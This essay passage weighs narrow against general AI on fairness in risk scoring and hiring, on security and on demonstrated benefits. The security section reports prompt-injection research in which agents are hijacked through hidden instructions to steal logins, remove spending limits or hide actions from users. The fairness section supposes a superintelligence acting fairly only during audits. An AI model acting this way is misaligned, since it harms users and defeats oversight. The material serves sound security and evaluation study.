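- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
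- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) × N of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

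FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Northpointe's standard was equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups, while ProPublica's was equal false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR). The equation shows that a tool can't meet both standards if the groups' base rates differ, unless it produces no false positives.

For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 2,000 people, whose base rates of reoffending are 50% and 20%. In the first group, 1,000 people reoffend. The tool labels 700 of them high risk, along with 175 of the 1,000 who don't reoffend, for a false positive rate of 17.5%. In the second group, it labels 280 of the 400 reoffenders high risk, along with 70 of the 1,600 who don't reoffend, for a false positive rate of 4.4%. The table shows what happens if the tool improves.

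| Tool | FPR at a base rate of 50% | FPR at a base rate of 20% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 0.8, FNR 0.3 | 17.5% | 4.4% | 4 |
| PPV 0.95, FNR 0.1 | 4.7% | 1.2% | 4 |

The better tool wrongly labels far fewer people, and the gap between the groups falls from about 13 percentage points to less than 4. But a person who won't reoffend is still four times as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second. This ratio depends only on the base rates, because PPV and FNR are the same for both groups and cancel out. It therefore stays at four however much the tool improves, until the tool predicts perfectly and both groups' false positive rates reach zero.

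In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been equal for both groups, this difference would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, largely because COMPAS also missed White reoffenders more often. The base rates explain much, but not all, of the disparity that ProPublica found.

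Replacing the software with a judge wouldn't avoid the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for any method of assigning risk scores, human or machine. They required a score to mean the same thing in each group, and required the average score to be equal across groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

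Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most. Chouldechova calculates that a tool could keep PPV equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate, but it would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. A court could instead use a different cutoff for each group, and two people with the same score might then get different labels. She thinks it may sometimes be best to let PPV differ between groups. The choice also depends on what a high score leads to, since a false positive might be welcome if it brought help finding work rather than a longer sentence. A legislature that classifies court tools as high-risk, as the EU has done, still has to make this choice.

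### Attitudes that direct tests miss

COMPAS produces a number, so anyone who knows the outcomes can check its errors. Stereotypes in a language model are harder to find because the model may give fair answers whenever a question is obviously about race or sex.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models for prejudice by giving them short texts in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race. Some of the texts were pairs with the same meaning. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted those speakers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 62.1% for the standard dialect. When the models had to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death, they chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for the standard dialect. Real courts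 would not decide a case on one social media post, so these figures are evidence of prejudice rather than an estimate of wrongful convictions.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models chose only positive words, such as "brilliant", but they linked African American English with words such as "lazy". The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's judgements of its answers. That training improved the direct answers but had no clear effect on the prejudice against the dialect. A developer who tested only the direct answers might have concluded that the training had removed the prejudice.

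*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast. On a standard test with ambiguous questions, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98% of the time. The researchers then asked eight models to pair words with social groups. In one example, GPT-4 paired "white" with all eight pleasant words on a list and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones. In a separate test, the models wrote profiles of two people and decided who should do which job. GPT-4 was more likely to choose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. Across the eight models, there was bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test.

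These tests force a contrast that real decisions may not require. The words "black" and "white" also have associations unrelated to race. A model that must give each person a different job can avoid a pattern only by refusing or choosing at random, and random answers complicate comparisons between models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 study, applied the word test to medical topics. On this test, zero means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.45, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. The larger model may have learned more stereotypes, but a weak model that often misunderstood the task would also score close to zero.

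### What hiring audits find in newer models

Hiring audits come closer to real decisions. In the usual design, researchers give a model applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applicants per model. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. That is more than the 1.6-point gap they cite from an experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies.

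None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Four showed no clear gap, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for Black applicants or for women is still unequal treatment, so most of the later models were still prejudiced, but in a different direction and often less strongly.

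Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 36 comparisons and, after correcting for that number, found no significant difference by race in any of them. The models usually recognized an obvious comparison as a test of fairness. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models identified it as a fairness test only 2% of the time when asked an open question. There was still no significant gap. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as the largest effect of race they measured, or more. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no bias in four models when they varied names by race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

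Names are a weak signal, however, and more detailed applications can give different results. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for the male versions, or roughly $590 to $1,690 on a salary of $60,000. But the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the descriptions. Real applicants' descriptions may differ in similar ways, and an audit that changes only names would miss the effect.

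Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent these gaps.

Whether progress has reduced prejudice depends on the measure and on whether "progress" means larger models or newer ones:

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
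| Processing African American English (Hofmann and colleagues) | Larger with smaller models | Larger models did better |
| Direct answers about African Americans (Hofmann and colleagues) | Larger with smaller models | Larger models did better |
| Hidden prejudice against the dialect (Hofmann and colleagues) | Larger with smaller models | Larger models did worse |
| Word associations (Bai and colleagues) | Larger with smaller models | Larger models tended to do worse |
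| Deciding who does which job (Bai and colleagues) | Larger with smaller models | No link with size |
| Callbacks by name (Gao and colleagues) | Models from 2024 onwards with one from 2023 | No preference for White names; many models favoured Black names |

The clearest improvement is in callbacks, and Gao and colleagues suspect it comes from changes in how companies train models to behave. If so, a developer could build a more capable model that is no fairer. The worst results for larger models come mostly from indirect tests of models up to GPT-4 and Claude 3. They are a reason to run the same tests on the models of late 2026, but they can't show how those models would perform.

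Removing inherited stereotypes may not be enough to prevent prejudice in agents that learn as they work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new biases while making decisions. For example, an agent could hire one worker from each of two groups in which workers succeed 80% of the time. There is a 32% chance that one worker succeeds and the other fails (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the agent then hires only from the successful worker's group, it will never learn that workers in the other group succeed just as often.

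### One model, many employers

A general model can also spread a prejudice further than a narrow tool. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If all ten use one model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 10%. Qualified applicants average one wrongful rejection either way, but with the shared model, everyone who is wrongly rejected once is rejected by all ten employers. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture.

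Small gaps between groups also add up. If every employer had used GPT-3.5 and its callback gap had held in practice, a million applications from people with distinctively Black names would have produced about 21,000 fewer callbacks than the same applications with White names. If employers had used a mixture of models, some of the biases might have cancelled out.

The market for hiring software is already concentrated. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

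Employers that share a supplier may still make different mistakes, because they write different instructions and list candidates in different orders. The developer of a shared model can also correct a fault for every employer at once, which is easier than retraining thousands of recruiters. But someone has to find the fault first, and an employer that sees only its own applicants may never learn that other firms rejected the same people.

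These harms are easy to underrate because each is small. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over five years, and discrimination wasn't among the five they considered most severe. The top of the severity scale was, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Discrimination can be rated that severe only if raters add up the harm from many separate decisions. The experts still gave every risk, including discrimination, more than a 5% chance of reaching that level.

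### Prejudice in a superintelligent system

The trends among existing models conflict, so they are a poor guide to superintelligence, and any rating for it has to be based on argument.

Such a system might well notice missing data and know how to collect it. It would still face the conflict between standards of fairness, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof applies to any method, however intelligent. In practice the conflict could become very small. With a PPV of 0.999 and an FNR of 0.001, the false positive rates in the earlier example would be about one in 1,000 and one in 4,000. Few people would object to that difference in a single court, though it could still matter if one system judged hundreds of millions of people. Reoffending may also depend on chance events that nobody can foresee, which would limit the accuracy of any prediction. Even a perfect forecast of arrests would reproduce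 any unfairness in whom the police arrest.

Learned attitudes are harder to predict. Even if a superintelligence surpassed people in moral thinking, as Bostrom suggests it could, it might explain why a stereotype is unfair and still act on it. It might also recognize well-hidden audits and behave fairly only during them.

AI might also put a new group at a disadvantage. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, some described by people and some by AI. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. This isn't proof of prejudice, because the models may have noticed real strengths that the human judges missed. But if AI systems came to make most decisions about jobs and contracts, the same preference could disadvantage people who write their own applications, whatever their race or sex.

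## Whether more capable AI is more or less secure

Whether more capable AI is more secure depends on the measure. A classification needs separate ratings for how easily an outsider can attack an AI system and how the system affects the security of everything else. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the people who fix them or the people who exploit them.

### How the weak points change

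A narrow classifier sorts its inputs into categories, and an attacker usually wants it to choose the wrong one. The attacker can alter the input. An image classifier adds up evidence from every pixel, so changes too small for a person to see can have a large combined effect. If each of 100,000 pixels shifts the total by 0.0001, the total moves by 10, which may be enough to change the label. The attacker can also plant false examples in the data the system learns from. This is called poisoning, and it can be hard to notice because the system may work normally on other inputs.

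General language models have an additional weakness, which prompt injection exploits. An ordinary email program displays a message without following any instructions in it, but a language model receives the message and its user's instructions as one stream of text and has to determine which parts to follow. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

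Agents also have logins and permissions, so someone who hijacks one can act with its user's authority. *I-HITL* (2026) tested three such attacks on ten models. Attempts to steal login details and to remove a spending limit each worked at least once against seven models, and attempts to take over an account worked against five. None worked against the Claude models. The paper recommends using the latest models but warns that a model's own resistance is "not a solid foundation for security", because new attacks keep appearing.

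The five example systems have different weak points:

| System | A likely way in | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | False structures in its training data | Wrong predictions, which a laboratory test could expose |
| COMPAS | False answers on the questionnaire | A lower score for one defendant |
| Knight Capital's program | A login to the firm's servers | Trades with the firm's money |
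| GPT-3 | Hidden instructions in a text it processes | Misleading text |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Hidden instructions in files or web pages | Whatever the agent's permissions allow |

### How often attacks on leading models succeed

The security firm Gray Swan tested leading models in a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and also hide it from the user. In one, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks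 of this kind, because contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, which real attackers usually can't.

A low success rate for one attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can try again. In a separate Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, but 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The observed 63% suggests that the attack works within a few attempts in some situations but would fail in others after almost any number.

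Newer models do much better on similar tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best rival model and between 24% and 53% against most rivals.

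These attacks were fixed in advance, but Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Its latest version trained on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each of them. When Fable 5.1 had no extra protection, 57% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Filters that look for injected instructions reduced the success rate to 13%. Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, where the target is unfamiliar and repeated attempts may raise an alarm.

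Every successful attack in that test came through Opus 4.8, the older model that handles flagged cybersecurity requests. Opus 4.8 received about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks worked. This shows that a safeguard against misuse can make a product easier to hijack if it passes work to a weaker model. It doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, since the flagged requests may have contained the more effective attacks.

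### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models resisted attacks better in several comparisons. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against Sonnet 4.5. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on writing compliance records from documents that contained hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials with three small open models, 56% with GPT-4o and 11% with Claude Sonnet 5. The figure for Sonnet 5 is an average, however, and attacks that aimed to falsify the record succeeded against it in 45% of trials.

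Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found a less consistent pattern. They ran 19 models as agents on 40 long computing tasks, with instructions hidden in places such as files and program output. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The table shows some of their results alongside those of other tests. The rates come from different attacks, so only rates in the same row can be compared.

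| Test | Models compared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6%, then 11.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, replayed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro | 45%, then 16% |
| Anthropic, 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 | 6.5%, then 1.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17.6%, then 41.9% |
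| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5 Nano and the larger GPT-5 | 8.4% and 26.3% |
| Anthropic, trained attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger Opus 5 | 19.5% and 90.9% |

The first three rows show security improving, and the last three show it getting worse. The second row slightly exaggerates the improvement because the replayed attacks included some that Gray Swan had chosen because they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, general ability is a weak guide to security. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on a hard science exam, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a company trains its models matters more.

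Greater ability can help an attacker as well as the user. GPT-5 often treated hidden instructions as a necessary part of its task, and it still completed the user's work in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user might have noticed nothing wrong. A weaker model might have failed at both the attacker's task and the user's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested models on hidden instructions from real websites, warns that some attack success rates are low only because the model produced no usable answer. In its tests, small models followed the instructions in 4.2% of runs and the leading companies' closed models in 0.6%. Some models warned about the hidden instructions but still followed them.

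Training agents against more attacks doesn't always make them more secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that such collections may contain the same attack many times.

### Access and autonomy compared with intelligence

The harm from hijacking depends on more than the success rate:

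expected harm = hostile items read × success rate × average harm per success

Suppose a chatbot that only summarizes web pages reads 1,000 hostile pages a year and is fooled by 20% of them. If each misleading summary costs its users $10, the yearly harm is $2,000. An agent that can make payments reads the same pages and is fooled by only 0.5% of them, but each successful attack costs $5,000. The yearly harm is then $25,000, more than 12 times as much, even though the agent is fooled one-fortieth as often. A more autonomous agent can also encounter more hostile content, because over days of work it reads more files and pages that nobody has checked first.

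The success rate of attacks also varies with the kind of access a model has. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding test, but when the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. The order reversed in later tests of Opus 5, where Gray Swan's trained attackers succeeded in 90.9% of attempts in coding but only 0.18% in a graphical interface. The attacks and scenarios differed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of access, but they show that a single rating for a model could be badly wrong for some of its uses.

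The software around a model also affects how secure it is. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding tools, and only 22% worked again. Part of that drop may be due to chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed on a second try even against the same model. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's browser tests, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without extra protection. None succeeded once Anthropic added filters on what the model reads and a check that blocks dangerous actions.

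The evidence therefore supports rating exposure mainly by access and autonomy. These determine how much damage an attacker can do, whereas intelligence has no consistent effect on how often attacks succeed. The main objection is that intelligence leads to access. Companies had little reason to give GPT-3 their passwords, because it couldn't have done much useful work with them, and they give newer agents more permissions because those agents are more capable. Intelligence then increases exposure indirectly, though people can prevent this by withholding permissions.

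Real incidents remain less common than the tests might suggest. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, still ranks prompt injection as the biggest risk for applications built on language models. Attackers may have easier targets at present, or victims may not notice the attacks. Successful attacks that hide themselves, as the contest required, would rarely be counted in incident statistics.

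### One ability in both columns

AI's ability to find flaws in software is both a risk and a benefit. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that people could use Fable 5's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage, but also credited its models with helping defenders secure critical software. OpenAI's agents used similar skills to break into Hugging Face in July.

A company can try to separate the risk from the benefit by controlling who can use the ability, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. But a defender checking a program for flaws may send the same request as an attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, while Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right, more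 defenders can get help without extra risk.

The number of known software flaws has risen sharply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that changes in how organizations report flaws also contributed. A recorded flaw usually existed before anyone found it, so a higher count doesn't mean that software has become less secure.

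Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published then, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI.

Attacks can increase even if the share of flaws that attackers use stays steady. According to Clubic, that share was still near 1.4% in November. If it applied to all 100,000 flaws, attackers would have used about 1,400, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025. A more useful figure is the number of flaws that attackers use within 31 days of publication, when many users haven't yet installed a fix. VulnCheck counted about 200 in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in the two previous years. That is good news for defenders, but Anthropic released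 Fable 5 only in June, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of the strongest models.

Repairs have kept up with the discovery of flaws in some places but not in others. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft has paid staff and controls its own code, but much of the world's software depends on volunteers, who may receive more reports than they can check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, although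 some repairs may not have reached the ledger.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can examine their own code before they release it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Each repair permanently removes a flaw, so a program that changes slowly could eventually have no easily exploited flaws left. AI can also help write the repairs. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

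Attackers need only one unfixed flaw. Publishing a fix can show them where the flaw was, and AI may help them exploit it before hospitals or factories install the update. Some old devices never get updates. Attackers also don't need the best model, because anyone can download open models that are only months behind it and remove their safeguards. But AI has not yet made every attacker competent. VulnCheck found that much of the AI-written attack code published in 2025 didn't work or was fake.

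A simple model shows why improvement on both sides may change nothing. Suppose a system has N flaws. Defenders find and fix each one in time with probability d, and attackers find each one with probability a. If these chances are independent:

chance that attackers find a way in = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ

With 100 flaws, the results are:

| Attackers find | Defenders fix in time | Chance of a way in |
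|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 39% |

Both sides are much better in the second row than in the first, but the chance of a break-in is the same. Defenders benefit only in the third row, where they miss one flaw in 100 instead of one in ten. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because attackers and defenders who use similar AI will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever acts first.

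The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people can install a fix before someone else can build a working attack. It also depends on how long defenders have the best models to themselves, and on whether new code, much of it now written by AI, adds flaws faster than people remove them. A growing number of early attacks would support the pessimists, even if the share of flaws exploited stayed at 1.4%. The optimists would have the better case if early attacks stayed level while the backlog of unfixed flaws shrank. A rise in the number of flaws that AI finds would not favour either side, because both expect it.

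### What this implies for superintelligence

Results for current models can't show how often attacks on a superintelligent system would succeed. Such a system might recognize every trick that works today. But its attackers could use powerful AI too, and Gray Swan's trained attacker has shown that a model with a good record of resisting attacks can quickly fail against a better attacker. A system would also be hard to test if the testers were less capable than its likely attackers.

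Conclusions about severity are safer than conclusions about likelihood. Anyone who hijacked the system could do at least as much damage as its permissions allowed, and might do more if the system could break into other computers. The table's entry of "uncertain likelihood, extreme severity" assumes that a superintelligence has broad access, and is reasonable for one that does.

Superintelligence doesn't clearly favour attack or defence either. If only defenders had it, they could repair software on a scale that people can't, though they would still have to wait for others to install the updates. If only attackers had it, they would probably have the advantage. If both had it, each side might use far more of it to keep up with the other, as Genewein and colleagues expect with cheaper AI.

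## Whether the largest benefits need general or superintelligent AI

In the three-row table, benefits rise from "moderate" for narrow AI to "very large" for superintelligence. If that is right, anyone who wants the largest benefits has to accept the risks of the more powerful types. The Future of Life Institute disagrees, arguing that tools built for specific problems can provide almost all the benefits people expect from AGI. Google DeepMind and Bostrom expect the greatest gains from general and superintelligent systems.

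The two sides rely on evidence of very different quality. Researchers have measured some benefits in patients or economic data, but others have appeared only in tests, and the largest are still predictions.

### What the institute means by a tool

The institute's examples include cancer diagnosis, pandemic prevention, education and safer roads. Its claim that tools could save millions of lives a year on the roads can't be right, because the World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. Preventing even half of those deaths would still be an enormous benefit.

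The institute uses "Tool AI" to mean any AI that people can control with as much assurance as its tier demands, so a tool doesn't have to be narrow. A general model that only answers questions could qualify, and so in principle could an AGI with a proof that people could control it. The claim is therefore mainly about avoiding uncontrolled systems that combine breadth, skill and autonomy. Aguirre adds that people could combine several tools into a larger system and still oversee it. He doesn't permanently rule out more independent AI, but wants humanity to choose it deliberately, once people know how to build it safely.

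So the institute could be right even if a benefit needs a general model, unless the benefit also needs that model to work without supervision.

### AlphaFold and an AI-designed drug

AlphaFold is the institute's best example. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. The work earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Blind tests measured the program's accuracy, but its effect on health is much harder to measure, because finding a protein's shape is an early step in developing a drug and researchers would have found some of the shapes without AlphaFold.

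The problem clearly didn't need a general system. But it suited a narrow one unusually well, because it was a single well-defined question and decades of laboratory work had supplied more than 100,000 answers to learn from. Many problems have neither a single well-defined question nor a large set of known answers.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is closer to a measured benefit for patients. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI program to choose the protein the drug acts on and another to design the molecule, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that finding the drug candidate took 18 months. In the Phase 2a trial, 54 patients received the drug and 17 a placebo. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 mg once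 a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before treatment, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

That difference is about 119 millilitres, but it comes from 35 people in a trial designed mainly to test safety. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial that will follow about 320 patients for a year. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026).

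Specialized programs were enough here too. They shortened the search for a drug, but not the year each patient must spend in the final trial, and a more intelligent AI might not shorten that either.

These cases show that purpose-built systems can be very valuable, but not that they can provide almost all of AI's benefits, partly because the institute chose successes. COMPAS and Knight Capital's program are also purpose-built, and neither is a good example of the benefits of such systems.

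Another argument for general models is cost, since each problem otherwise needs its own narrow tool. Suppose a narrow tool costs $10 million, while a general model costs $10 billion to build and $1 million to adapt to each problem. The general model becomes cheaper after about 1,100 problems ($10 billion ÷ $9 million saved per problem). With only narrow tools, the most valuable problems would be covered, but thousands of smaller ones might never get a tool. This comparison leaves out the general model's risks, which could easily outweigh the saving.

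### What general models have added

General models have produced striking results in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Four points that form a square with sides of length 1, for example, have four such pairs out of six. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

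A later proof concerns a problem called 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could do much better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026) reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then strengthened. For a million numbers, this saves about 1.1% of the steps (1 − 1,000,000^−0.0008), before counting any extra work the new method needs. Researchers had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems are hard, so the result matters a great deal to theory, although its practical benefit so far is close to zero.

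Narrow programs can make mathematical discoveries too. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, after its designers turned the search into a game with a score. Most open problems are harder to turn into a game, so generality probably helps in mathematics. Autonomy matters less, because a person or a proof-checking program can examine the result before anyone relies on it. A tool that only produces proofs could therefore provide this benefit.

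Medical diagnosis is a similar case. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard published cases, against 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, against 47%. Despite the title, a system that only diagnoses patients isn't superintelligent by the usual definitions.

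The comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), points out that the study didn't include specialists, who usually handle such hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation can't establish what happens to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

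The gap between a test score and a benefit can be large. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have hard-to-diagnose illnesses, and a correct diagnosis leads to useful treatment for 30% of them. Replacing generalists with the system, which is right 47 percentage points more often, would help another 141 people (1,000 × 0.47 × 0.3). If the patients would otherwise have seen specialists who were right 70% of the time, the system would help only 39 more (1,000 × 0.13 × 0.3).

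Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, attributes more of MAI-DxO's success to the general models it uses than to the way Microsoft combined them. Their breadth is useful because a rare disease can affect any part of the body. But Microsoft used the models for a single task, and a doctor could review every diagnosis, so MAI-DxO too could count as a tool.

Software is a harder case for the institute. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. If a person had to approve every 50 lines and spent five minutes on each batch, the 10,000 approvals would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Automated tests could replace much of that checking, but some of the speed comes from letting the AI continue without human approval.

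The best economic evidence doesn't yet show large gains from using general models. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from building AI rather than using it. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". However, GDP misses some benefits, such as free answers to people's questions, and companies may need years to reorganize their work around AI.

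| Benefit | Evidence | Was generality needed? | Was autonomy needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Accuracy measured; effect on health unclear | No | No |
| Rentosertib | Measured in a small trial | No | No |
| New mathematical proofs | Proved; few practical uses so far | Probably helpful | No |
| Better diagnosis | Shown in a simulation | Probably helpful | No |
| Large software projects | Shown in individual projects | Yes | For much of the speed |
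| Higher productivity | Measured, but small and disputed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cures for most diseases and ageing | Predicted | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence supports a modest version of the institute's claim. Most of the benefits demonstrated so far need only narrow AI or closely supervised general AI. This does not settle whether the same will be true of the largest predicted benefits.

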